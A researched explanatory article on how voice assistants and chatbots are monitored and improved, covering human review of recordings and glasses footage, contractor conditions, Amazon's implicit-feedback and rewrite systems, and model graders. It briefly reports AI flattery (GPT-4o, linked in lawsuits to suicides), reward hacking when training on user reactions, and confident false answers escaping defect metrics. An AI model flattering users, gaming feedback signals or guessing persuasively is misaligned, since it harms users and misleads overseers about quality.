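False wakes made this worse because reviewers had to transcribe recordings whether or not customers had meant to make them. One person said that each reviewer transcribed as many as 100 unintended recordings a day. The rule existed because engineers need examples of false wakes to reduce them, but it meant that people listened closely to conversations that nobody had addressed to Alexa.

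In July 2019 the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS reported that a reviewer working for a Google subcontractor had given it access to more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings. The journalists counted 153, about 15 percent, that the assistant had made accidentally, without a clear wake word. A leaked collection is not a random sample, so this share is not a reliable estimate of Google's overall rate. Google replied that its language experts reviewed about 0.2 percent of audio clips and that the clips were not linked to accounts. The journalists had still found some of the speakers from names and addresses in the recordings.

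Later that month the Guardian reported on Siri. Smith (2025) recalled in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* that Apple's contractors regularly heard extremely sensitive information and that the company had no specific procedures for dealing with it. Similar reports about Microsoft and Facebook followed.

The Verge reported in August 2019 that Apple and Google had paused human review, while Amazon continued it and offered a clearer way to opt out. Amazon's earlier privacy settings had let customers exclude their recordings from the development of new features, but people might still hear those recordings during regular review. The new text in the Alexa app included an acknowledgment of manual review for the first time, though TechCrunch pointed out that customers had to go through three levels of settings to see it.

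Apple made the biggest change, adopting the opt-in and employees-only rules that still apply to Siri audio. Google said it would resume review only for users who had confirmed their consent. Amazon still relies on customers to change a setting, and now describes human review openly in its answers to privacy questions.

### What users agree to now

The companies have a good case for some human review. Nico Acosta, who ran a platform for building voice apps at the software company Twilio, told Fortune that all speech engines need training on real audio, which a person has to transcribe. Studio recordings would not contain the kitchen noise, accents and half-finished sentences that cause the most trouble. Alexa sometimes mistook the French "avec sa" for its wake word, and the Spanish "hecho" for "Echo". Engineers can generate test sounds for such phrases, but only after discovering that Alexa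 mishears them.

Reviewers are also useful where users' reactions are misleading. Users who enjoy flattery may thank the chatbot and talk to it for longer, and software that learned only from their behaviour could treat these reactions as a sign of success. Several lawsuits allege that GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model that was excessively flattering, contributed to suicides. A reviewer following written criteria can give a flattering reply a low rating even if the user liked it.

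This does not establish that users have agreed to human review. Someone who works with Project Lily's prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. IBTimes Australia reported that users in some of the chats asked ChatGPT to keep what they said confidential. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI had told users about human reviewers, the company didn't answer directly, but it pointed to a help page after publication.

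Tom's Hardware found that the notice on that page was at least two years old, so OpenAI had disclosed the practice, but not where most people would learn of it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, explains training on chats and how to opt out, but doesn't mention that people read them. But OpenAI's help page does. It lists improving models among the reasons staff and service providers may open chats, and adds that OpenAI logs all such access. The table shows the companies' current terms for consumer accounts.

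| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Google (Gemini) | Anthropic (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people may review chats to improve the model | Unless the user opts out | While the Keep Activity setting is on | If the user lets Anthropic use chats to improve Claude |
| Who may review them | Authorized staff and service providers | Trained reviewers, including some from service providers | A small number of people involved in training |
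| Protection of identity | Reviewers see no usernames, and a filter masks personal details | Google disconnects chats from accounts before service providers get them | Anthropic removes the user ID before any review and filters sensitive data |
| Chats outside this review | Temporary chats | Temporary chats | Incognito chats |
| Uses that continue after opting out | Abuse and security investigations, support, legal matters | Protecting Google, its users and the public | Safety work on conversations that safety classifiers flag |

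Opting out of ChatGPT's setting protects only later conversations, so earlier chats remain eligible for review. OpenAI leaves the setting off by default for business and education customers, so they get more protection without having to opt out.

Anthropic's terms look more like Apple's, and Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* ties review to the user's permission. When Anthropic introduced the choice in 2025, existing users had to make it by a deadline if they wanted to keep using Claude. BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats* advised people who objected to disable the option in the notification, which suggests that it was already switched on and that anyone who clicked "accept" without reading would have agreed.

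An opt-in system gives users more control but makes the sample less representative. Suppose a tenth of users volunteer and the assistant fails on 5 percent of their requests, but on 8 percent of everyone else's, perhaps because volunteers are more experienced. The overall failure rate is 7.7 percent. A random sample of 1,000 requests from volunteers would put it at about 5 percent, with a margin of 1.4 points, and a larger sample would narrow the margin without correcting the error. Companies could reduce this problem by paying a cross-section of users to take part, but that would be expensive, and people who know that someone will listen may not talk to their speaker as they usually do.

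### Meta's contractors and the footage from its glasses

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, runs an assistant on its apps and smart glasses. In 2025, four of its contract workers told Business Insider that they could see users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses. Some users talked to the assistant as if it were a friend or romantic partner, and sent it selfies and explicit photos. According to Smith, the contractors found unredacted personal data more often in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies.

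Four people are too few to establish how common this was, but Meta acknowledged that contractors on personalization projects may have access to some personal information. It said that it deliberately limits what contractors see and instructs them on how to handle such information.

Meta's AI glasses have a camera, so wearers can ask the assistant about whatever is in front of them, and it processes the image along with the question. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, were reviewing material from the glasses. The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* summarized what the workers said they had seen, including people leaving the bathroom naked, people having sex, and bank cards. The workers labeled objects in the images and read transcripts to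 check whether the assistant had answered correctly.

UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* explained that ordinary photos and videos from the glasses go to the wearer's phone, and that the material Meta's reviewers saw came from requests to the assistant. Some of those requests were accidental. When a speaker wakes by mistake, it can upload a few seconds of talk, and glasses can also upload a view of the room.

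Meta's software blurs faces before review, but a former employee said it sometimes misses them, especially in difficult light. Blurring a face also does little for privacy in some cases. Futurism's *Meta Had the Worst Possible Response* described one in which a man left his glasses on a bedroom table and a reviewer saw his wife undressing.

Meta says that photos and videos are private, and that it gets clear consent before people review "AI content". Even if every wearer understood those terms, the woman in the bedroom had not agreed to anything. Fortune (2026) reports that lawyers have amended a US lawsuit over the glasses to include bystanders. Smart speakers raise the same problem with guests and children, but a camera also captures people who don't speak.

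Sama's workers had signed extensive nondisclosure agreements, and they worked under cameras in offices where they could not have personal phones. Some of these measures protect the people in the footage, because a reviewer with a phone could copy it. But the workers said that anyone who asked questions risked losing their job. Less than two months after the Swedish reports, Meta ended its contract with Sama, which issued redundancy notices to 1,108 employees on April 16, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people*.

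Meta said that Sama did not meet its standards. Sama replied that nobody had ever notified it of any failure. A representative of the Africa Tech Workers Movement alleged that the standards were "standards of secrecy". Whatever Meta's motive, reviewers elsewhere could reasonably conclude that speaking up is dangerous. That is bad for monitoring as well as for the workers, because reviewers are the ones who notice when the blurring fails.

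### Hurried work and changing guidelines

Pay varies widely. One Project Lily contractor reported earning more than $50 an hour. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America, found a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. It drew on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. Two-thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent were paid for that time. Only 23 percent had health insurance from their employer, though some of the work involves disturbing material. The union campaigns for these workers and the survey was small, so the exact percentages may not hold for the whole industry.

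Two of its other findings bear on the quality of the labels. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half said the time was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87 percent said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. A reviewer who lacks time or doesn't know the subject can still choose a rating from one to seven, and that rating will look the same in the data as a careful one.

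One Project Lily contractor told 404 Media that the guidelines changed frequently and had at times contradicted one another. Some change is unavoidable, since a company that discovers its chatbot flatters people has to tell reviewers to start penalizing flattery. But scores from before and after such a change don't measure the same thing.

A change in guidelines can easily shift the measured failure rate by more than the sampling error. Suppose reviewers fail 5 percent of replies, and a new guideline leads them to fail 3 percent of the replies they would previously have passed. The measured failure rate rises to almost 8 percent although the chatbot hasn't changed. That rise is twice the 1.4-point margin of error for a sample of 1,000, and a larger sample would not remove it. If guidelines contradict each other, with one document favoring warmth and another restraint, two conscientious reviewers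 can give the same reply a six and a two. A model trained on both scores may give it a four, which neither reviewer would have chosen.

Companies can test for this by giving the same replies to two reviewers, but the raw rate of agreement is misleading when failures are rare. Two people who each failed 5 percent of replies at random would still agree on 90.5 percent of them, nearly always because both passed the reply. Agreement of 92 percent would therefore be poor, with a score of about 0.16 on Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Companies can also check whether reviewers' standards change over time by including some old replies in each new batch. If the old replies start getting different scores, the standards have changed, and the company should allow for that before judging whether its assistant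 has got better or worse.

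## How user behaviour reveals failed answers

Reviewers can check only a small sample of requests, but users react to many more. Someone who gets the wrong song may say "stop" or repeat the request more slowly, and the log records either reaction. Such behaviour is implicit feedback, because it suggests satisfaction or failure without the user rating anything. It is easy to collect, and it comes from the person who knows what the request meant.

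Amazon engineers explained in several papers from 2020 to 2022 how they used implicit feedback to repair the older Alexa. The papers predate Alexa+, but they are still useful because they describe most of the method, including its central assumption that a request succeeded if nothing suggests it failed. That assumption is riskier now that the assistant composes its own answers.

### Signs of a failed request

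*A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) lists signals that can help software detect a dissatisfied user. Some come from the user's behaviour and others from the assistant's reply or internal components. None proves that a request failed, so the table pairs each signal with an invented example and a harmless explanation.

| Signal | Example | Harmless explanation |
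|---|---|---|
| Interruption | The user talks over the answer | The user has heard enough |
| Stopping or cancelling | The user says "stop" during a song | Someone is at the door |
| Rephrasing | The user asks for a song again in different words | The user wants another version |
| Correction | "No, I said Austin" | The user misspoke the first time |
| Frustration | The user swears at the speaker | The user is joking |
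| Abandonment | The user leaves a booking unfinished | The user's plans changed |
| Error message | "I don't know that one" | The question has no answer |
| No response | The assistant stays silent | The user was talking to someone else |
| Low confidence | The speech software gives its best transcript a low score | The transcript is right anyway |
| Delay | The answer takes several seconds | The answer is right |

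Software can combine these signals, since an error message followed by a rephrased request is better evidence of a failed answer than either alone. Amazon's tools for detecting dissatisfaction and rephrased requests both had F1 scores above 0.70. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged requests that were correctly flagged, with recall, the share of relevant requests that the tool finds. If precision and recall were both exactly 0.70, the dissatisfaction tool would catch 70 of every 100 real failures and wrongly flag 30 other requests. Random mistakes largely cancel out over millions of requests, but consistent ones do not.

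Amazon Science's *How Alexa can use song-playback duration to learn customers’ preferences* described a system that inferred people's musical tastes from how long they played songs. The researchers had no customer ratings, so they checked the system's predictions against playback times on other dates. This can show that playback times predict later playback times, but it can't distinguish music people enjoyed from music they left playing after leaving the room.

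### Turning complaints into training data

Identifying a defect, meaning an interaction that failed the user by the company's measures, doesn't show engineers which part of the assistant to repair. Park and colleagues wanted to improve how Alexa interprets requests. When annotators examined 1,000 defects, they traced only 14.3 percent to a wrong interpretation. Another 29.8 percent came from wrong transcripts, and in 24.8 percent Alexa had interpreted the request correctly but responded badly. The annotators couldn't determine the cause of the rest.

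The engineers therefore trained a defect identification model to pick out the failures that better interpretation could fix. It learned to predict which requests the dissatisfaction tool had flagged, using the same information as the interpretation software, such as the user's words and whether the device had a screen. If the model can predict a failure from this information, the interpretation software should have enough information to avoid it. But when a music service is briefly down, the failed requests look just like successful ones, so the model cannot pick them out. Among the defects the model selected, the share due to wrong interpretation rose to 39.0 percent.

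A second model, the defect correction model, worked out what Alexa should have done. The engineers trained it on more than eight million pairs, each containing a failed request and a rephrased version from the same session that showed no sign of failure. They assumed that the interpretation of the rephrased request was also correct for the original. The model learned to choose the best interpretation from a shortlist, so it could also suggest corrections for failed requests that nobody had rephrased.

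The two models together produced more than 300,000 corrected examples. These made up about 3 percent of the data the engineers used to train a new final stage for the interpretation software, which could move a lower-ranked interpretation to the top of the list. In one case, a user had asked about the weather at Mission Beach, and Alexa had replied that there were no missions near Long Beach, California. The updated system recognized that the question was about the weather.

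To evaluate the update, the engineers ran both versions on the same live requests without letting the new one affect users. The versions agreed more than 99 percent of the time. Annotators compared the two interpretations for 2,000 requests on which the versions disagreed. They judged the new version's better in 367 cases and the old version's better in 196. Another 1,412 were ties, and 25 were impossible to judge.

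The update brought a small net gain of 171 cases, or 8.5 percent of the sampled disagreements between the two versions. Because the versions disagreed on less than 1 percent of requests, this amounts to roughly less than one request in a thousand overall. The estimate is rough because the sample took 200 requests from each of ten subject areas, regardless of how many requests each area usually received. The gains varied by subject. On general knowledge, the update did better in 77 comparisons and worse in 25, but on shopping it did better in only 9 and worse in 7. Amazon could repeat the process every week, so small gains might add up.

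An A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the changed version and the rest get the old one, showed a much larger improvement than the annotators found. It covered about 20 types of request and more than 100 million live requests. Where the two versions behaved differently, the defect rate fell from 72.9 to 42.2 percent. But the dissatisfaction tool that counted these defects had also supplied the training labels, so the update may have learned some of the tool's mistakes along with users' real preferences. This makes the annotators' result valuable as a separate check.

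### How Alexa learned from rephrased requests

In 2020, Ponnusamy and colleagues described a system that learns from users how to rewrite failed requests. When a voice assistant mishears "play Imagine Dragons" as "play maj and dragons" and apologises, some people give up, but others repeat the request more clearly and get their music. The system can then use their second attempt to correct the same error for other users.

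The system first divided three months of logs into sessions, each containing one customer's requests on one device with no more than 45 seconds between consecutive requests. If someone asked for a song, waited a minute and asked again, the two requests belonged to separate sessions, and the system did not learn any connection between them.

It then replaced the exact words of each request with Alexa's interpretation. People can ask for the same album in dozens of ways, and few of those wordings are common enough to give reliable statistics. Grouping requests by interpretation still left about a million different items, but with many more examples of each.

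Each session became a path from one interpretation to the next, ending in success or failure. If the user's last words were "stop" or a similar interruption, the system removed them and marked the session as a failure. It did the same if Alexa couldn't fulfil the last request and the user gave up. All other sessions counted as successes, apart from some special cases the engineers didn't describe.

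This is an absorbing Markov chain. In a Markov chain, the chance of each next step depends only on the current position, and "absorbing" means that some positions, here success and failure, end the path. The system estimated the chances by counting. If an interpretation occurred 1,000 times and was followed by a particular other one 200 times, the chance of that step was 0.20.

To find a rewrite for an interpretation s, the system gave every possible replacement t a score:

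score(t) = P(success | t) × [P₀(t | s) + P₁(t | s) + P₂(t | s) + …]

Here P(success | t) is the chance that a session ends successfully right after t, and Pₙ(t | s) is the chance that a user who starts with s has reached t exactly n requests later. The score is the chance that a session starting with s ends successfully with t as its last request. The system adopted the t with the highest score, but only if that score exceeded P(success | s), the chance that s would succeed immediately.

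As an invented example, suppose that Alexa mishears a request from 100 users. Five get what they want anyway, 55 give up after Alexa apologises, and 40 rephrase. The rephrased request succeeds 90 percent of the time, so it scores 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. The original scores only 0.05, so the system adopts the rephrased version.

Once the rewrite is in place, all 100 users get the better wording immediately, and if they all wanted the same thing, about 90 will succeed. The score of 0.36 is therefore not a prediction of the rewrite's success rate. The rule also protects requests that already work. If 70 users had succeeded at first and only 20 had rephrased, the rewrite would have scored 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 against 0.70 for the original wording, and the system would have left the request unchanged.

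Computing all the scores at once would have taken a lot of computation. If Q is a table of the chances of moving from each interpretation to every other, the sums in square brackets are the entries of I + Q + Q² + …, which equals (I − Q)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. With a million interpretations, Q has a trillion entries. Most are zero, though, and users rarely try more than a few times, so the engineers followed the paths from each interpretation separately and stopped after five steps. The system then turned the winning interpretation back into words, taking account of how often Alexa had interpreted each wording that way.

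### Results and bad rewrites

Annotators judged 93.4 percent of 5,679 different rewrites to be accurate. A neural network that the engineers had trained to produce rewrites from pairs of failed and successful requests scored only 55.2 percent on the same requests. It could rewrite any request, including rare ones, but it had no way to detect that a request already worked.

Amazon then ran an A/B test for more than two weeks, in which the rewrites reduced the defect rate by over 30 percent. That figure covers only the requests for which the system had a rewrite, not all requests to Alexa.

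Three months after launch, the engineers counted the rewrites that had made a statistically significant difference. For every one that made things worse, 11.8 made things better, close to the 12.0 estimated from the annotators' judgements. Each rewrite counted equally, however many people it affected.

Some of the failures came from users who had settled for something other than what they wanted. The system turned "play carter five by lil wayne" into "play carter four by lil wayne", which is a different album. The engineers suspected that requests like the original had usually failed during part of the period covered by the logs, so people had asked for something similar instead. In another case, "play swaggy playlist" became "shuffle my songs". The users had tried several ways of getting the playlist before falling back on a general command, and the system counted their sessions as successes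 because that command worked.

The engineers said they could fix overly general rewrites fairly easily with rules or another model, but that a changed song or artist was hard to detect because such a change is often right. They relied on a filter to remove bad rewrites after launch. They also kept sending a sample of traffic to human annotators every week, as a check that didn't depend on user complaints.

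### When repairs distort later feedback

When a voice assistant successfully rewrites a failed request, it changes the user behaviour that showed the rewrite was needed. Ponnusamy and colleagues analysed this problem in a 2022 paper, using the example of "play theme", which Alexa often heard when people had asked for the song "Team". Once the system rewrote the request to "play team by lorde", users stopped rephrasing. The logs then recorded "play theme" as successful, so the system treated the rewrite as unnecessary and dropped it. Users began to rephrase again, the system relearned the rewrite, and the cycle repeated.

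Treating every rewrite as if the user had said it causes the opposite error. Suppose "play la da dee" works well until a faulty rewrite changes it to "play lady". Users complain about the wrong song, and the system counts the complaints as evidence that the original request needs rewriting. It may then recover slowly or not at all.

The new version recorded the user's original words separately from the rewrite and compared the results with and without rewriting. It weighted the rewrite according to the estimated probability that rewriting led to more successes. If the user then said something that looked or sounded like the rewrite, the system reduced the rewrite's weight, since a near-repetition suggests that the user still hadn't got what they wanted.

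In an A/B test lasting nearly six weeks, the new version had fewer defects than the old one in all six languages. The reductions ranged from 22.73 percent in German to 31.22 percent in French. The new version also scored 27.45 percent higher on a measure of how well a system finds good rewrites while avoiding bad ones.

The engineers acknowledged several weaknesses. Like its predecessor, the system inherited the errors of the model that scored each interaction. It also performed poorly on rare and highly personal requests, for which it had too few examples. And if a popular rewrite stopped working, its long record of success could outweigh new complaints for some time, so many customers might get bad results before the system stopped using it. Amazon used separate, faster checks to limit the damage.

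### Failures that nobody complains about

All of these systems can learn only from failures that show up in their records. In the invented example, 55 people gave up after an apology, so the system counted their sessions as failures. If all 100 had instead asked a factual question, and Alexa had given a plausible but false answer that those 55 believed, they would have said nothing more and the system would have counted their sessions as successes. The original request would then have scored 0.60 instead of 0.05, and the system would have preferred it to the better version, which would still have scored 0.36.

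Experiments suggest that users' reactions can fail to reveal errors in an answer. For *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) asked 96 crowd workers to judge answers to ten questions and planted errors in some of them. One answer recommended a Spanish region for its Malbec, a wine that the region doesn't produce. The errors had no statistically significant effect on workers' satisfaction or on their confidence in the answers, even though the researchers had tried to make the errors easy to detect.

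People may even prefer an answer that they suspect is wrong to no answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people 18 questions with prepared AI responses. Participants rated false answers as less accurate than true ones, so they had some sense of which were wrong. But they rated their satisfaction with false answers at about three out of five, and with unexplained refusals at little more than one.

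Explaining a refusal helped when refusals were rare, but participants were still slightly more satisfied when there were no refusals. Average satisfaction was 3.38 in the group that saw nine true and nine false answers, and 3.21 in the group that saw eight of each and two refusals with explanations. The difference was barely significant. Participants were judging other people's questions and were not affected by the answers, so they might have cared more about accuracy when asking about their own medication.

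These results matter for Alexa's measures, which count an apology as evidence of failure but usually don't count a confident falsehood. A company that rewarded engineers only for reducing defects would give them a reason to make the assistant guess more often.

Experience makes users more sceptical of an assistant, but it can still persuade them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants dealt repeatedly with an assistant that argued for an answer. Its success rate at persuading them fell from 56 to 35 percent over four trials, as feedback showed them that it was often wrong. The rate then rose to 61 percent in a final trial, in which they were less confident of their own answers. People who ask a smart speaker a factual question usually get no such feedback.

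The defect rate that a company measures is roughly the true failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that users notice and by the share of those that they visibly react to. Suppose an assistant fails on 10 percent of requests, users notice half of the failures, and they react to 80 percent of the ones they notice. The company would measure a defect rate of 4 percent. If the assistant became more convincing, so that users noticed only a quarter of its failures, the measured rate would fall to 2 percent even though no answers had improved. In an A/B test, this would look like a success, because random assignment makes the two groups comparable but doesn't correct for the failures that users miss.

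Users can complain even when an assistant answers correctly. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) analysed about 620 pieces of feedback on speech assistants. More than half mentioned problems with the quality of the conversation, while less than a quarter mentioned a failed task. Some users said they stopped paying attention because even simple questions got overly detailed replies. If such a user interrupts, the answer may have been correct but too long.

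### Learning from chatbot users

Chatbot users give other signals, such as copying an answer or clicking an emoji. These signals are mostly positive, which makes silence harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a copied answer as one that the user both liked and bothered to act on. If users like 60 percent of answers and copy one in ten of those, they copy 6 percent of all answers. The other 94 percent get no reaction, even though users liked more than half of them. Counting silence as failure would therefore be misleading, just as counting it as success was for Alexa.

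The user's next message often contains more information. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a language model classifies that message as positive, neutral or negative feedback on the previous action. Its instructions list "simply move on to the next stage" as a possible positive sign, but tell the model to lean towards negative when the message sounds neutral. This rule is more cautious than Alexa's, though it can still count a false answer as a success if the user believes it and moves on.

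Researchers have had mixed success training chatbots on such reactions. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two large collections of real conversations. They found that using what people said in their feedback, as well as whether it was positive or negative, improved a model's answers to short test questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a model to predict which replies would receive a "Love" reaction, then used its predictions to train a chatbot. The predictions reliably indicated how users would react to new versions. But training for positive reactions also led to reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in ways its developers didn't intend. Meta therefore had to balance these reactions against separate goals for helpfulness and safety.

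### What Amazon has published about Alexa+

Amazon's public figures on Alexa+ mostly concern how much people use it. In March 2026, a month after the full US launch, an Amazon director told Modern Retail that customers were talking to Alexa twice as much as before and completing three times as many purchases as with the older version (*Amazon says customers make three times more purchases on Alexa+*). The director argued that use would normally level off once the novelty had passed, but use of Alexa+ was still growing.

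Continued growth in interactions is some evidence that people find Alexa+ useful, and a completed purchase is better evidence than a conversation. But interactions also increase when people have to repeat themselves or answer follow-up questions, so an assistant that took three attempts to set a timer would record more of them than one that succeeded immediately.

Some failures only show up much later. According to BGR's *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026* (2026), some users have found that Alexa+ sets reminders for the wrong date or time. Someone who misses a Thursday appointment because a reminder was set incorrectly on Monday may well complain, but a system that starts a new session after a 45-second gap would not connect the complaint to the original request. BGR also reported that some users had gone back to the original Alexa, which is a strong sign of dissatisfaction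 but reveals little about which answers caused it.

In a December 2025 talk, transcribed in Kazuya's *Building and managing conversational AI at scale*, Amazon engineers explained that Alexa+ is hard to make accurate because one request can involve several decisions, and errors compound. To set a reminder, the language model has to choose the right expert system, operation and details, in that order. If it were 98 percent accurate at each of five steps, it would complete about 90 percent of requests correctly. The engineers at first responded to bugs by adding examples to the model's instructions, but this eventually made accuracy worse, and fixing a problem in one area often caused one in another. A repair to Alexa+ therefore has to be tested on requests unrelated to the original fault, whereas a stored rewrite affected only the wording it replaced.

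The most specific evidence on measurement concerns video search on Fire TV and on Echo speakers with screens. In *From Demo to Production*, Mehta, Joshi and Sivashunmugam (2026) explained why user behaviour was not enough to identify failed answers. A customer might ask for "Jurassic Park Rebirth" when the film is called *Jurassic World Rebirth*. Software that looks for the closest title can return a different, real film with high confidence, and nothing in the system flags the error. Clicks don't reliably reveal it either, because customers rarely click when using their voice.

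The team therefore used a model grader, a language model that scores another system's results against written criteria, to judge how relevant the films were. The grader agreed closely with three human experts on 281 searches, but such graders can perform much worse on other tasks. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) found in *Catching One in Five* that a model grader missed most of the real defects in a customer service system that handled transactions.

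Mehta and colleagues scored the results from 0 to 1, giving more credit for relevant films near the top of the first five. Adding fallback methods raised the score from 0.51 to 0.70 on searches that look easy but often go wrong, such as those with misheard or misremembered titles. For misremembered titles alone, it rose only from 0.58 to 0.65, well short of the team's goal of near-perfect results. The test sets deliberately included a high proportion of difficult searches, so neither these scores nor Amazon's usage figures measure how often Alexa+ fails in people's homes.

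Past behaviour is also a poor guide to requests that people are only beginning to make. Searches such as "movies for date-night?" rose from less than 1 percent of Fire TV traffic to nearly 6 percent in the two years before the paper. A test that matched the old traffic would have given them almost no weight, so the team also writes test searches for features that Amazon hasn't launched yet.

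## How software reads conversations for quality and danger

An interruption or a rephrased request only suggests that something went wrong, but a language model can read both the request and the reply, as Amazon's model grader for film searches does. Companies use such models to score replies, summarize what large numbers of people are doing, and find conversations that may lead to harm.

| Use | What goes in | What comes out | Who sees it |
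|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | One conversation and written criteria | A score for each criterion | Engineers, mostly as averages |
| Summarizing | Up to millions of conversations | Topics, with descriptions and counts | Researchers, and the public if the company publishes |
| Flagging danger | Conversations from ordinary use, sometimes with the account's history | An alert on a small share of them | Safety reviewers, and occasionally the police |

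### Scoring replies

People take a long time to judge a whole conversation. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) tested how well a model could do the grading instead. They used 242 conversations with voice agents, programs that handle customer service by speech. The 120 retail conversations were mostly about returns, exchanges and cancellations, and the 122 telecom conversations were about picture messages, lost service and mobile data. Annotators spent roughly 24 to 36 minutes on each conversation, so one person would need about 120 hours to grade them all. By comparison, Alexa's reviewers in 2019 had about half a minute per clip.

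Three people and two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored the conversations on the same written criteria. The table gives the average scores for five of the criteria. The human figures come from the one annotator the researchers chose as their baseline. All rows except the last are shares between 0 and 1.

| Criterion | Telecom: person | Telecom: GPT-4.1 | Telecom: GPT-5 | Retail: person | Retail: GPT-4.1 | Retail: GPT-5 |
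|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation recall | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Safety recall | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Irreversible actions taken only after the customer confirmed | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Goal reached despite a speech recognition error | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Turns needed to recover from an error | 1.67 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 2.51 | 1.88 | 2.02 |

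The widest gap concerns irreversible actions, such as cancelling an order or changing a phone plan. The annotator found that the telecom agent nearly always asked the customer first, but GPT-5's ratings put the figure at only 19 percent. (The paper describes people as stricter on safety, but they were more lenient, since it defines a higher score as a safer agent.) Singh and colleagues suspect that the models made mistakes when an agent passed a risky request to a human colleague, which was the right thing to do but can look like a failure to finish the task.

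The first two rows of the table also suggest that the models misapplied the criteria. Confirmation recall and safety recall have almost the same definition, since both measure how often the agent asked for confirmation when it should have. Yet for the same conversations, GPT-5 gave the telecom agent nearly full marks on confirmation recall and 0.20 on safety recall. Much of that difference probably comes from how the researchers worded or presented the two criteria. A company that saw only the safety score would conclude that its agent was unsafe.

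The models overestimated how often agents recovered from speech recognition errors. The annotator found that the telecom agent went on to do what the customer wanted in only 5 percent of such cases, compared with 32 percent in GPT-5's assessment. This is the more worrying mistake for a voice assistant, because a company relying on the grader would underestimate the damage done by mishearing. The agents often misheard names, order numbers and email addresses, sometimes even when customers spelled them out.

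The human scores have problems too. In one telecom set-up, the three annotators counted averages of 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 turns to recover from an error. Some of their scores for confirmations exceed 1, though these scores are shares and cannot be above 1. One annotator's retail scores are identical in all three set-ups, so they provide no independent check on how the set-ups differ.

Overall agreement between human and model scores depended on the industry. Singh and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two across ten criteria, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly. In retail it was 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5, but in telecom only 0.30 and 0.59. Even the retail figures overstate the agreement, because the number of recovery turns is on a larger scale than the other criteria and dominates the calculation. Without it, the published averages give correlations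 of about 0.70 and 0.76.

All of these figures compare averages, which can match even when the individual judgments don't. If a person and a model each fail 10 conversations out of 100, their averages are identical, but they may not have failed any of the same conversations. Matching averages may be enough for an engineer who wants to know whether a new version is better, but they don't help someone who has to find the customers whose orders the agent wrongly cancelled.

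A company can correct for a model's errors when they are consistent. On names, numbers and other critical details, the annotator's telecom scores were about 1.7 to 1.8 times the models' in every set-up, so multiplying a model's score by that factor gives a reasonable estimate of the human score. This doesn't work for recovery from errors, because the human scores themselves varied so much. Newer models may do better than GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which both date from 2025, but a company would still have to check each criterion against people's judgments before trusting the scores.

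A better model would still lack information that isn't in the transcript. In a pilot study reported in *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), 26 college students submitted ChatGPT conversations and described what they had wanted and how it had gone. They rated their satisfaction 4.19 out of 5 on average, yet reported that 23.1 percent of the tasks had failed. The students chose which conversations to submit, so this isn't ChatGPT's general failure rate. But a grader that reads only the transcript can't detect that a polite, complete answer was useless for the student's assignment.

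### Summarizing what millions of people do

Companies also want to know what people use an assistant for, and nobody can get an overview by reading one chat after another. Anthropic described a system for this in *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). It works in stages:

1. A language model reads each conversation and writes a short description of what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
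2. Other software converts each description into a list of numbers, arranged so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups those that are close together.
3. A language model gives each group a title and a summary, again without private details.
4. Clio drops groups that contain too few users or conversations, and another model checks the remaining summaries for information that could identify someone.
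5. Clio arranges the groups under broader headings, which analysts can browse.

An analyst might see the size of a group of conversations about repairing bicycles, but not a particular person's message about a broken chain. To test the method, called Clio, Anthropic created almost 20,000 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94 percent accuracy. Real conversations are messier, so this result is better evidence about the grouping than about the accuracy of every summary.

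Clio doesn't need a list of topics in advance, so it can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that were producing spam with similar prompts. It removed the accounts because the pattern broke its rules, even though no single conversation did. To remove them, it had to trace a group of conversations back to individual accounts. The summaries therefore hide individuals from most analysts, but the company can still find them.

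OpenAI's main study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), sorted messages into categories the researchers had fixed beforehand. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations and picked one message from each, leaving out users who had opted out of training or said they were under 18. Privacy Filter, the masking software described earlier, removed identifying details. A language model then labelled each message, using earlier messages as context, and the researchers worked with the labels without reading the messages.

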